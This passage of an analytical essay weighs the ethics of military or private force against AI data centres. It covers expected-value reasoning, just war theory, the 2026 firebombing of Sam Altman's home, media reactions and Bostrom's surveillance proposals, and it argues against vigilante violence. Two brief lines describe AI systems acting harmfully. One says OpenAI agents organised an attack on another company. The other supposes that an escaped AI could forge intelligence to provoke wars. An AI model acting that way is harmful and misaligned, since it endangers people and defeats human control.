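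The expected-value case for force is stronger when the target is weak. If the chance of nuclear war is only 0.1%, the expected death toll from war falls to 5 million, and a strike would be expected to save more lives than it takes as long as the extinction risk is above about 0.2%. But a weak country's project is also less likely to produce superintelligence.

This arithmetic leaves out the people killed in the strike and those whom a safe AI might have saved with better medicine. It also holds only if a strike can't make the AI danger worse, but an attacked country might rebuild in secret and in a hurry. History News Network quotes Bismarck comparing preventive war to "committing suicide for fear of death", which is close to literally true of attacking a country that can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

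### Adding the people who might come later

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the second and third was far greater than the difference between the first and second, though most people think the opposite. He reasoned that the survivors of the second outcome could rebuild and civilisation might last for a vast stretch of time, whereas extinction would rule this out.

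Suppose that a trillion more people will live if humanity survives, which would take about 10,000 years at today's population if each person lives for eighty years. The strike in the original example lowers the risk of extinction by three percentage points, which is now an expected gain of about 30 billion lives. If the survivors of the nuclear war recover, the expected death toll is still 250 million. The expected gain fell just short of the expected death toll in the original example, but now exceeds it by more than a hundred to one.

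This result depends far more on whether the strike lowers the total chance of extinction from all causes than on how many people die in the war. If the war would end humanity 60% of the time, it adds three percentage points to the chance of extinction and cancels the benefit. A three-point rise in the danger from other projects whose developers start to rush would also cancel it. Nobody can measure effects of that size or be confident that they add up in the attacker's favour.

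Many philosophers also reject extending the argument from present to future people. On one common view, an act is bad only if it is bad for someone, and people who never exist lose nothing. Extinction would still be a catastrophe for the 8 billion people alive, but whether force would do more good than harm would again be a close call.

Another difficulty with counting future people is that very small probabilities start to justify almost anything. With a trillion future lives at stake, even the sceptics' 0.12% supports a strike with a 5% chance of killing 5 billion people. With a thousand trillion, a risk of about one in a million is enough. A government that reasoned this way could attack over any alarming rumour about a new technology.

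Supporters have two replies. One is that they aren't relying on tiny probabilities, because the median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave 5%. This is a good reply for anyone who accepts that figure. The other is that a sensible decision-maker ignores extremely small chances. Most people probably do decide this way, though any cut-off is somewhat arbitrary. A strike could also lead to extinction, and that chance gets multiplied by the same enormous number. A case for war that works only after adding trillions of unborn people therefore shouldn't persuade a government.

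A strike that only delays the disaster is worth far less than in the original calculation. If it works, it gives 8 billion people two more years. With a 10% risk of extinction and a 30% chance that the strike works, the expected gain is about 480 million years of life. A 5% chance of killing 5 billion people who each had forty years left means an expected loss of 10 billion years, about twenty times as much. Delay can still be valuable if people use it to make AI safe or agree on a treaty, but then the case for the strike depends on evidence that they would.

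### Who may be harmed?

Adding up lives ignores whether the people harmed have done anything to deserve it or to lose their protection from harm, which most people think matters. McMahan calls a person liable to attack when something they have done means that attacking them would not be unjust. He argues that being likely to do wrong in future isn't enough, because a person can still change their mind. Planning and preparing a wrong can be enough, as in the criminal law of conspiracy.

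McMahan's main example is a country whose leaders are secretly planning to start an unjust war in a year. Its soldiers are training at their bases, unaware of the plan. The usual theory allows attacks only on people who are engaged in fighting, so McMahan concludes that it leaves a preventive war with no legitimate targets. He thinks the theory is mistaken and that the right test is moral responsibility for a threatened wrong. By that test, the soldiers bear a little responsibility, because they chose to join an organisation that fights on command and had the bad luck to serve bad leaders. But some were coerced into joining, some would refuse the order to fight, and some will have left by the time it comes. The attacker can't tell which soldiers these are, and so kills people knowing that some of them are innocent.

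It is harder to judge whether engineers in a data centre are morally liable to attack than whether soldiers in a barracks are. The engineers chose their work and understand it better than an ordinary soldier understands grand strategy. On McMahan's view, an engineer who privately thought the project had a 10% chance of killing everyone would bear more responsibility than one with honest reasons to think it safe. But many work on small parts of the system, and some took the job to make AI safer. Responsibility for a risk is also not enough to justify killing someone. If disabling the machines would stop the project, killing the engineers is unnecessary.

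A data center's guards, electricians and cleaners may not know what its chips are computing. Unlike soldiers, they never agreed to take part in an attack. People living nearby, and patients whose hospital keeps its records on the same servers, have no responsibility at all. Their deaths could be justified only as an unintended side effect of preventing something much worse.

This makes an attack on an empty building far easier to defend than one on a working site. McMahan notes that Israel aimed to destroy only the reactor at Osirak and timed the raid to avoid casualties, and for that reason he doesn't count it as a preventive war. An AI strike could try to meet the same standard by giving people time to leave, but the warning would probably make the strike less effective.

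The older tradition offers some support for treating a country that cheats on a treaty differently from one that never signed it. Hugo Grotius, the seventeenth-century Dutch jurist whom McMahan discusses, thought a state could not attack merely to forestall a distant threat, but could do so as part of punishing a crime already begun. A country that secretly breaks a treaty limit on training has at least wronged the other members, unlike a country that never signed. But that wrong may not be serious enough to justify bombing.

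### Absolute limits and supreme emergency

Some people hold that deliberately killing innocent people is wrong, whatever the consequences of not doing so. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe took this view in 1956, when she opposed an honorary Oxford degree for Harry Truman because he had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

Michael Walzer, whose *Just and Unjust Wars* supplied the test of "sufficient threat", comes close to this position but allows one exception, which he calls supreme emergency, when a danger is both very near and of an unusual and horrifying kind. He thinks Britain may have faced one after the fall of France in 1940, when it stood alone against the Nazis and could attack only by bombing German cities. He thinks the exception no longer applied by 1942, once the Soviet Union and the United States were in the war, so most of the bombing, including that of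 Dresden in 1945, was a crime. He also holds that leaders who are right to break the rule are still guilty of what they did.

Extinction is clearly horrifying enough to count as a supreme emergency, but its nearness is much less certain. Estimates range from a few years to never, whereas in 1940 the German army was already in France, just across the Channel from Britain. The idea of an emergency is also harder to apply to a danger that might last for decades. Walzer saw this problem with nuclear deterrence, which he defended only as a response to a permanent supreme emergency. He thought people had a duty to find a way out of it. If AI created another permanent emergency, governments could excuse almost any measure for as long as someone knew how to train a large model.

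But a strike on a data centre doesn't usually need this exception, because it aims to destroy machines. The exception would matter if the attacker wanted to kill the staff deliberately or to threaten a city. An absolute ban on deliberately killing innocent people therefore still allows some strikes, as long as their side effects are proportionate.

That condition is hard to meet when the side effects include a possible nuclear war. The attacker would be risking the lives of billions of people who never agreed to it. Critics of AI companies make the same complaint about developers, and anyone who accepts it also has to take it seriously when a government bombs a laboratory.

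### Who has the right to decide?

Even if one strike would be justified, a general permission to make such strikes might be a disaster. Walzer objects to an old argument for preventive war, that a balance of power keeps countries free and that fighting early, before the balance tips, brings smaller losses than fighting late. He answers that power is always shifting somewhere, so states that followed this advice would fight endless wars to no purpose. A writer quoted in Mises Review adds that the permission would encourage wars that leaders "wrongly believed or claimed" to be necessary.

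In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban compares rules by what would happen if states generally followed them. He concludes that a rule against striking first is valuable mainly because it prevents wars, and that a general licence for preventive war would make them too frequent and too routine. He allows a narrow exception for serious threats from rogue states, by which he means militaristic countries with a record of violence and a growing capacity for more.

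An AI company in a peaceful democracy isn't a rogue state in this sense, however dangerous its product. Luban also excludes threats whose gravity doesn't depend on the target's deliberate actions, because including them would justify too many wars. This probably rules out strikes based only on fear of an accident. Someone could object that the developers deliberately take the risk even if they don't intend the harm. That objection has some merit, but it would also apply to many risky laboratories and power stations.

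Shue (2005) reads Luban's article as largely a defence of the Bush administration's policy, and asks whether that policy made the world safer or more dangerous. The worry about Luban's exception is reasonable, because Iraq in 2003 was militaristic and had attacked its neighbours, but the invaders were wrong about its weapons.

Any permission to use force that one state claims is also open to its rivals. A Chinese official could use Hubinger's figure of more than 10% in the calculation above to conclude that China should destroy Anthropic's data centres. Americans who would reject that conclusion need to explain why the same reasoning would justify an American strike on China. If their explanation is that America can be better trusted with AI, they are worried about domination, and the argument from extinction no longer supports them.

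Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the threats would be mutual, but say that they are not recommending attacks and that mutual threats may discourage escalation. Even if such threats do discourage escalation, that doesn't justify carrying one out. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may dismiss the whole danger as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but also lead them to underestimate the risk of uncontrolled AI. If so, moral permission to use force might do little harm at first and become most dangerous just as leaders began to believe in superintelligence.

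Yudkowsky has a more consistent answer, since he would apply the ban to everyone. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, he argues that good states make their violence predictable and avoidable. A published limit on training that also binds the attacker comes closer to that standard than a secret judgement that a rival has gone too far. But being a state isn't enough to make force lawful in this sense. A commenter on the essay pointed out that states often use violence capriciously, and that in the English Civil War Parliament drew its legitimacy from following norms the king had broken.

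Buchanan and Keohane (2004), in *The Preventive Use of Force*, tried to design institutions that would deserve such trust. They think preventive war can be justified only within a system of rules that protects weak countries from unjustified attack. A state that wanted to attack would have to do the following:

- sign a contract with a diverse group of other states before acting
- present its evidence to the UN Security Council
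- agree in advance to let an impartial body judge the attack afterwards
- accept penalties if its evidence turned out to be false or its force excessive

States that opposed the attack would also face penalties if the review found them wrong. If the Security Council blocked the proposal, the state that made it could take its case to a coalition of democracies with similar rules.

This would improve on MIRI's draft treaty, which also provides for a later review but may let the United States and China veto findings against themselves. Buchanan and Keohane suggest treating votes on the review as procedural, since the veto doesn't apply to procedural votes. They also suggest that an attacker deposit money beforehand, so that it can't refuse to pay compensation. Any government that was confident in its intelligence could agree to these terms without much risk.

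Their scheme fits AI less well in other ways. A coalition of democracies would exclude China, whose consent matters more than almost anyone's, and a strike might destroy the evidence that reviewers needed. A government that bombed a harmless data centre could be punished after a review, but if governments blocked a strike and extinction followed, nobody would be left to punish them. The rules would therefore discourage strikes more than they discouraged inaction. That would be a sensible precaution if most alarms are false, but a serious defect if the danger is as great as Yudkowsky believes.

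## Does the argument also justify violence by individuals?

Buchanan and Keohane's rules, like most tests in just war theory, assume that the attacker is a government. But someone who thinks a company is about to kill everyone might decide to attack it without waiting for a government to act.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Early on 10 April 2026, a man threw a firebomb at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. It set a gate alight and hurt nobody. Prosecutors say the man was Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old who had travelled from Texas to kill Altman. They say he then went to OpenAI's headquarters, struck the glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down with people inside. Police arrested him there.

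According to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), he was carrying a document called "Your Last Warning" that argued against AI, called for the killing of AI executives and their investors, and asked others to join him. Newsday (2026) reports that his writings also warned of "impending extinction".

Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reports that the suspect's lawyers blamed mental illness at a bail hearing, saying he had begun seeing a psychiatrist in February and had more than one diagnosis. The judge accepted that he might be seriously mentally ill but kept him in jail, citing the time he had spent planning. A person can sincerely fear extinction and also be too unwell to reason sensibly about what to do.

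Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty on 5 May to eight state charges, which carry 19 years to life. Two are for attempted murder, and one of those concerns a security guard (OPB, *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home*, 2026). He also faces two federal charges, with maximum sentences of 20 and 10 years. His lawyer accused prosecutors of "turning a vandalism case into an attempted murder" (Bloomberg Government, *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says*). In June police were trying to identify a woman who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout, because they thought she might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026).

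At a hearing on 8 July the defence said he was suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack. The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August, as ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reported. Prosecutors had not yet proved any of the charges.

### Other attacks and threats

Four days before the firebombing, someone fired 13 shots at the front door of Ron Gibson, a city councillor in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son slept inside. The attacker left a note reading "NO DATA CENTERS". CBS News' *Indianapolis city councilor says his home was shot at 13 times* connects the shooting to a data centre proposed for a local neighbourhood. In June authorities charged five people with conspiring to commit murder at a martial arts event at the White House, and the Miami Herald (2026) reports that data centres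 were among the group's listed grievances.

The shots fired near Altman's home two days after the firebombing probably don't belong on this list. Police arrested two people for negligent discharge of a gun, and OpenAI said the incident had nothing to do with Altman.

Researchers at GNET, a network that studies extremism and technology, see the attack on Altman as part of a quiet rise in anti-technology violence over several years. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found some of the most threatening language in local disputes over where to build data centres. It also found widespread anger about inequality and the concentration of wealth.

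So fear of extinction seems to explain only part of this violence. The note in Indianapolis was about a building. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, adds that violence and threats against public figures have increased across American politics, which AI can't explain. He found the most alarming reaction to the firebombing in Instagram comments, where members of the public cheered it for reasons unrelated to extinction. Threats also come from the other side. The AI critic Gary Marcus said an investor had called for violence against him.

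### The charge of incitement

Most people think you may use force against someone who is about to kill your family. Some critics argue that anyone who expects AI companies to kill everyone must also think it is permissible to attack their executives. If such people condemn violence, the critics say, they are either hiding their real view or don't believe in the danger.

Mowshowitz collected many versions of this argument from social media. In the best of them, a critic argues that Yudkowsky has endorsed enormous violence against other countries to stop superintelligence, so his only possible objection to smaller acts is that they would be less effective. The critic wrongly claimed that Yudkowsky favours using nuclear weapons, but the same argument can be made about conventional airstrikes.

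Another complaint is about language. Days after the firebombing, the AI engineer John Alioto debated the podcaster Liron Shapira, who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 at about 50%. Alioto didn't blame Shapira or Yudkowsky for the crime. In Shapira's *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, he makes two separate arguments:

- Nobody can justify a number like 50%, so nobody can use it to justify an airstrike.
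- The policy in the TIME article is reckless even if the number is right, because it makes no exception for allies, for countries that never signed the treaty, or for the people working inside a data centre.

He also pointed out that people who trace a long chain of events from today's chatbots to the end of the world still find it hard to imagine how talk of airstrikes might influence a listener.

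Shapira replied that a treaty leads to force only if a country breaks the rules, just as any law that a government enforces leads to force only if someone breaks it. This is a good answer to the claim that Yudkowsky was calling for violence in general. It works less well for a country that never agreed to the rules, and Alioto was right to press Shapira on that.

But Alioto's strongest objections are to a foreign policy. Only a government can carry out an airstrike, and someone who took the TIME article literally would lobby for a treaty. His point about influence also relies on a speculative chain of cause and effect, which is the kind of reasoning he distrusts. Violent language of any kind may make an unstable person more likely to act. Still, neither airstrikes nor treaties appear in the prosecutors' public summary of "Your Last Warning", and a single case with a disputed motive is weak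 evidence about cause.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky responded in April with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He starts from his distinction between lawful force, which people can predict and avoid, and unlawful force. He wants the law to be the only thing Altman has to fear, and the one change he wants is for it to forbid everyone, including Altman, from building superintelligence.

The next step in the argument is that a ban must hold everywhere. If data centres were legal only in Iceland, a superintelligence built there could still kill people in a city that had driven out every AI company. Yudkowsky compares superintelligence with other dangerous products. Customers can decide whether to use a product that endangers only them, and a city or country can regulate one that harms bystanders, such as cigarettes. A product that kills people on the other side of the planet is a matter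 for treaties.

He then argues that no person or company in the industry is indispensable. If Demis Hassabis tried to close Google DeepMind, the laboratory he runs, Google would replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed. Researchers are all working on the same problems, so if one died, another would make a comparable discovery a few months later.

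Partial success is therefore worth very little. Stopping one coal power plant leaves slightly less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, but in Yudkowsky's view, stopping 5% of AI research would not save 5% of humanity, because everyone would still die, only a little later. So private violence fails even by the standards of someone who cares only about preventing extinction. Yudkowsky compares it to killing puppies because your child has cancer, which would not cure the cancer however sure you were of the diagnosis.

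He says people who feared nuclear war in 1945 reasoned the same way. They worked for international controls rather than attack the owners of uranium mines, because such attacks would have left every country's reasons to build a bomb in place.

The argument about replacement is convincing for an industry with several well-funded rivals. Even destroying an entire data centre would probably delay a leading company by only days or weeks, and losing one executive might delay it less. But "a little later" has some value to people who want time to negotiate a treaty, so Yudkowsky's argument depends on the delay being tiny as well as temporary, which it probably would be.

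Some commenters thought the comparison with puppies was unfair. Unlike puppies, Altman has some influence on the problem, and an attacker may hope to frighten other executives into stopping. A better argument against such an attack is that frightened executives can instead hire guards and work in greater secrecy. This would make AI projects harder to inspect, and a treaty would depend on inspections.

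Yudkowsky's weakest argument is that the people who taunted his side for not being violent would never have done so if violence could slow AI down, so their taunts show that it can't. But the taunters might be wrong about what helps them, or they might enjoy being cruel.

### What if an attack would work?

These arguments don't explain why an effective attack would be wrong. Yudkowsky chose to argue from ineffectiveness because he thought it would persuade even readers unmoved by morality. Mowshowitz writes that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective", and that people dwell on its ineffectiveness because almost everyone already agrees that it is wrong. These are fair defences of their sincerity, but they don't supply the missing explanation.

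Ordinary self-defence covers only an attack that is happening or about to happen, when there is no time to get help. An executive asleep at home isn't attacking anyone, and people who fear his company can still appeal to legislators, courts and voters.

Individuals also lack the authority to make this decision. Informed people disagree enormously about how dangerous AI is, and someone has to decide what to do in the meantime. An individual who uses a firebomb to stop AI development takes that decision away from everyone else, including people who share the fear but want a different remedy. This is wrong even if the attacker turns out to be right about AI.

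The commenter on *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* who cited the English Civil War also argued that governments can suppress the peaceful means of holding powerful people to account, and that people with no other recourse will defend themselves. That objection is strong under a dictatorship but weak in a country where campaigners can still sue companies, publish books and win votes.

Individuals are also more likely than governments to be wrong. In 2003 the American government had satellites, spies and thousands of analysts, and it still went to war over weapons that Iraq no longer had. A person acting alone has none of these, and has nobody to check their reasoning beforehand. If they are wrong, they harm other people, such as a guard at the site they attack.

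The risk of error grows with the number of people who could act. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. Suppose many people want to do good, and any one of them can take some drastic step alone. If the step is in fact harmful, sensible people will mostly hold back, and the person who acts will be the one who most overestimated its value.

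If each of *n* people has an independent probability *p* of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does so is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

| People able to act | Each has a 2.3% chance of error | Each has a 0.1% chance of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 21% | 1% |
| 100 | 90% | 10% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 63% |

A rule that allowed people to attack whenever they were sure it would help would therefore lead to harmful attacks almost every time, even if nearly everyone applied it well. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they should instead defer to the judgement of the group. Someone who is tempted to attack should take the fact that thousands of equally worried people have not done so as evidence of a mistake. This evidence is weaker if the others are holding back because they fear prison rather than because they think the act is wrong.

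The curse also applies to companies and governments. The AI company that goes ahead with a dangerous system will tend to be the one that most underestimates the danger. Article XII of MIRI's draft treaty lets any member launch an attack without a vote, so the government that attacks will tend to be the one that most overestimates the danger. There are fewer governments than frightened citizens, and governments have better information, but their mistakes can start wars. Requiring several states to agree before a strike would reduce this risk.

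One can still invent a case in which private force would be right. Suppose you knew that a machine would kill everyone within the hour, and that nobody else could be reached in time. Most people would let you break into the building and switch it off, so Mowshowitz's rule of "no exceptions" is stricter than common morality. But the example depends on your knowing what will happen and having no alternative, and neither was true of anyone who was angry at an AI company in 2026.

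### Does peaceful protest work better?

Yudkowsky also says that statistics favour movements with nonviolent doctrines, especially in countries with functioning police. The best-known figures come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), in which the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, compared with 26% for violent ones. Chenoweth and Stephan think this is largely because far more people join peaceful campaigns, and because soldiers and officials are more willing to change sides.

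These campaigns were trying to overthrow governments, expel occupiers or break away from a country, whereas a lone attacker who wants an industry regulated has a different goal and is not part of a campaign. Critics also say that the division between violent and nonviolent campaigns is too simple. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots by unarmed crowds had often accompanied transitions to democracy, including some that people remember as peaceful. Movements may also turn violent because they face harsher governments, which would make violence look less effective than it is.

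Research on terrorism is more relevant to the firebomb case. In *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006), Max Abrahms studied 28 groups and found that together they achieved only 7% of their 42 policy aims. Those groups were larger and better organised than one man acting alone, but their aims were often also very ambitious.

Studies of American protest have had more mixed results. Omar Wasow found that nonviolent Black protests in the 1960s moved nearby white voters towards the Democrats, while violent ones moved them towards the Republicans, possibly by enough to decide the 1968 election. Ryan Enos and colleagues found that the 1992 Los Angeles riot increased local support for spending on public schools. Neither study concerned an attempt to kill someone.

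One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, who had reviewed the research on protests, was 90% confident that peaceful protests work, 80% confident that violent ones don't, and only 40% confident that violent ones backfire. Another replied that journals may be reluctant to publish evidence in favour of violence, and that successful movements tend to play down their own violence. This commenter's example was the Weather Underground, a militant American group of the 1970s, some of whose members later got university posts. A third commenter pointed out that the members' later success doesn't show that their bombs advanced their cause.

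The evidence indicates that a small group that turns to violence will probably fail. The case against violence needs other reasons too, because someone can always persuade themselves that their case is the exception.

### What the campaign groups say

PauseAI, which lobbies governments and organises protests for a halt to advanced AI, condemned the attack on Altman. The suspect had posted 34 messages in its public chat group. According to Mowshowitz, none of them explicitly called for violence, and the suspect held no position in PauseAI and joined none of its formal campaigns. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay reported second-hand that both PauseAI and another group, Stop AI, had rejected the suspect's interest in violence before the attack.

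Mowshowitz accepted that PauseAI sincerely opposes violence but thought it should be more careful with its language. PauseAI's statement had presented the movement as the peaceful path that would prevent such extreme situations, and he thought this risked inflaming tensions further. He also criticized a statement from Stop AI. He wants campaigners to stop calling AI developers murderers and saying that the companies brought violence on themselves. He thinks they can still say that superintelligence will kill everyone, if they believe it, because that claim is about cause and effect and doesn't accuse anyone of murder.

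Stop AI goes further than PauseAI by practising civil disobedience, and police have arrested some of its members for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices. The group is committed to nonviolence, and in late 2025 it expelled a co-founder after one of its leaders said the co-founder had punched him in an argument about the organisation. The co-founder disappeared within days. Stop AI feared that he might attack OpenAI and warned both the company and the police, and OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices. No attack followed, and he was still missing as of July 2026.

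## Why has the public reaction been so hostile?

Most people who know of these proposals probably learned of them from a headline. Many headlines made the proposals sound worse than they are, but some of the hostility is a reasonable response to what Yudkowsky and Stokes wrote.

### From "airstrike" to "nuke"

Yudkowsky's TIME article reached the White House within a day. At the press briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy of Fox News told the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, that an expert expected everyone on Earth to die unless AI development stopped. He asked whether she agreed that this did not sound good. She laughed, remarked on his delivery and said that the government had a process for handling the risks of AI. The exchange was comic even though Doocy had mentioned only the prediction and not airstrikes.

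Coverage elsewhere gave the airstrikes more attention and exaggerated them. Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* says in its second paragraph that Yudkowsky wants the world to "threaten to nuke countries that won't stop researching the new technology". The passages from TIME that follow contain no such threat. They mention destroying a data centre by airstrike, and the offence is building a GPU cluster, not doing research.

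The headline is fairer than the paragraph. Yudkowsky ranked preventing extinction above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and anyone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone will prefer a war that leaves survivors. But preferring nuclear war to extinction isn't the same as proposing to start one. He might have avoided some of the confusion by writing "conventional airstrike" and leaving out the nuclear exchange, though that would have hidden a risk he thought governments should accept.

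Vice also made the serious argument that nuclear weapons already exist and people have seen what they do, while the danger from AI was still hypothetical. Its dismissal of AI systems as "stochastic parrots", programs that recombine text without understanding it, was less convincing. That view was common in 2023, but it is hard to reconcile with the OpenAI agents that organised an attack on another company in July 2026.

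Some prominent people in the industry were just as hostile. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told Yudkowsky on Twitter that April that his scaremongering was already hurting people. In June the investor Marc Andreessen called fear of AI a cult in his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, and cited calls for airstrikes on data centres as a sign of how extreme it had become. Andreessen had money in AI companies, but people with no financial interest in AI could also object to bombing data centres. Despite the hostility, Yudkowsky was not shunned, and in September TIME put him on its list of the hundred most influential people in AI.

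### Three accounts of the Stokes report

The Stokes report of August 2026 met a similar reaction, although its author is a conventional Washington analyst who recommended an exercise, not an attack. The Malaysian newspaper The Star ran a fairly careful headline, *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). Wilkins mocked the "brilliant idea" of bombing Chinese data centres "to smithereens". A week later, Collins (2026) left out the word "consider" in the headline *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, and credited those words to a former Obama official.

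The error then entered a database of AI incidents hosted by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in an AI-generated entry titled *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*. The database carries a warning not to treat its entries as the OECD's views, but someone who finds the entry in a search may not notice it.

The think tank's own publicity erred in the other direction. CNAS's executive summary refers to intervening "to stop China from developing AGI" but never mentions strikes. *Sharper* (2026), a CNAS newsletter that promoted the report on 2 September, describes it as a study of the choices and risks facing both countries. It also recommends an essay in which Stokes and a colleague urge President Trump to discuss military AI with Xi Jinping and agree on ways to prevent accidents. Stokes wants both this diplomacy and the planning for strikes, though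 he would seem a moderate from the newsletter alone and a warmonger from the headlines.

Chinese commentators took the report seriously. The news site Guancha, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), conceded that a think tank's report is not government policy, but objected that openly discussing such strikes damages relations between the two countries and that a technology nobody has built yet does not justify attacking civilian buildings. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026) quoted Peng Jiahao, an AI researcher in Shanghai, under a headline that attributed the talk of strikes to American anxiety.

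The angriest reply came from Hu Xijin, a former editor of the nationalist newspaper *Global Times*. In *胡锡进：若美军事打击中国数据中心，应反击其本土目标* (2026), he wrote that China should treat a strike on its data centres as a declaration of war. He said it should attack American bases and data centres in Asia, and then targets in the United States, using intercontinental missiles with conventional warheads. He thought China could easily afford the missiles. He also wanted China to have more than 1,000 usable nuclear warheads as soon as possible, and invited Chinese think tanks to answer the report with proposals of their own.

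Hu stressed that he was writing as a private citizen and said he wanted to make an attack unthinkable, rather than start a war. His article is still useful evidence, because it shows a well-known commentator planning retaliation against American soil within about a week of the report's publication, before anyone had attacked anything. His choice of weapon is also alarming, because the Americans could not tell whether an incoming missile carried a conventional or a nuclear warhead.

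### Is it nuclear brinkmanship?

The arms analyst William Hartung criticised Stokes for brinkmanship, which means taking a dispute to the edge of war so that the other side gives way first. Guancha reported that Hartung warned a strike on Chinese data centres could start a war between two nuclear powers, and called it extremely reckless to attack the centres over how China might or might not use them.

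If the roles were reversed and Xi Jinping threatened to bomb Silicon Valley unless the United States dismantled OpenAI within six months, hardly any American politician would agree to do it, even one who was worried about AI. Giving in would invite further ultimatums. The government would more likely hide its data centres, speed up its research and promise to retaliate. China would then have to back down or start a war, and the danger from AI would have grown in the meantime.

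A low threshold for war could even help an AI that had escaped human control. Without building a weapon, such an AI could forge evidence of a secret cluster in Russia and frighten other governments into attacking, much as false intelligence about Iraq's weapons led to the invasion in 2003.

Supporters reply that the critics have imagined the wrong threat. Yudkowsky was describing how a coalition that already included the United States and China would enforce a treaty, and a country that defied both would be in a far weaker position than America in the example. They add that if the danger is real, doing nothing also risks everyone's life. This is a good defense of a treaty that includes both powers, but it doesn't defend Stokes, who was considering how one of them might attack the other.

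### Does it discredit milder rules?

Some people who want AI regulation wish nobody had mentioned airstrikes. They fear voters will associate licences and safety tests with bombing. Andreessen's essay shows how an opponent of regulation can use the most extreme proposal against all the others.

There is little evidence that this has happened. Two months after the TIME article, hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, signed a statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Britain held an international summit on AI safety that November. Perhaps both would have gone better without the article, but it clearly didn't stop prominent people and governments from taking up the subject.

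The article may not have helped the moderates either. In experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson and colleagues found that a group's radical demands did not by themselves raise support for moderates in the same movement. Activists often hope that extreme demands will raise this support by making milder ones look reasonable, and sociologists call that a positive radical flank effect.

A better answer from supporters of force is that governments need to know in advance what will provoke an attack. Yudkowsky thought vague threats had helped cause both world wars, and Hendrycks and colleagues want states to spell out what they would not tolerate. If a treaty might lead to war, its advocates should also say so before anyone signs it. Hiding that possibility to win votes would be dishonest, and opponents would discover it anyway.

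A plain threat prevents miscalculation only if the other side knows what to avoid. The MIRI treaty includes a published limit on training for this purpose. Beijing could learn from the Stokes report that some Americans were thinking about strikes, but not what would trigger one, so the report caused much of the alarm of a threat without showing China how to avoid a strike. 蕃新聞's *美智庫竟把「轟炸中國AI資料中心」列入選項* (2026), an overview from Taiwan, noted the awkward timing, since the US and Chinese governments were preparing their first formal talks on AI safety.

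Stokes could fairly answer that he was writing for officials in Washington, not threatening anyone. Governments usually do such planning in secret, partly to avoid this kind of reaction, though secrecy would also have kept critics like Hartung from pointing out the flaws.

### Would enforcement need a police state?

The deepest philosophical objection is that even if a ban on superintelligence worked, enforcing it might leave the world under a government that people could not remove. The ban would have to hold everywhere, and its supporters expect to need it for decades. As training methods improve, smaller and smaller computers will be able to do the forbidden work, so inspectors will have to look inside more and more buildings. They will also have to watch researchers. An authority strong enough to do all this in every country would have no rival to restrain it, and AI would make its surveillance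 easier.

Bostrom set out the case for accepting some of this in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the paper with his urn of inventions. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of half of global economic output for more than a decade.

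He calls the present arrangement the "semi-anarchic default condition", and it has three features:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when each gains by not cooperating.
- People's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation if they could.

The first weakness matters most for what Bostrom calls "easy nukes", an imagined case in which anyone could have made an atomic bomb at home from common materials. Even if only one person in a million wanted to use one, cities would not survive. The second weakness matters for weapons that give an advantage to whichever state strikes first, or for pollution that each country has reason to produce even though the total is ruinous.

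Bostrom therefore considers countering easy nukes with preventive policing so thorough that it could stop almost anyone in the act. His example, which he names with heavy irony, is a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck. Its cameras and microphones send a continuous recording to computers, which alert a human officer if the wearer seems to be making something forbidden. He also considers a form of world governance to counter dangers from states, one that could enforce decisions on even the strongest countries.

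He says that the hypothesis gives a reason for measures such as the tags, but that other reasons may outweigh it. He does not say that the hypothesis is true, or that anyone should start issuing the tags. He raises the possibility of developing the surveillance and leaving it switched off until a danger appears, but admits that this "turnkey totalitarianism" is risky even if nobody intends to use it.

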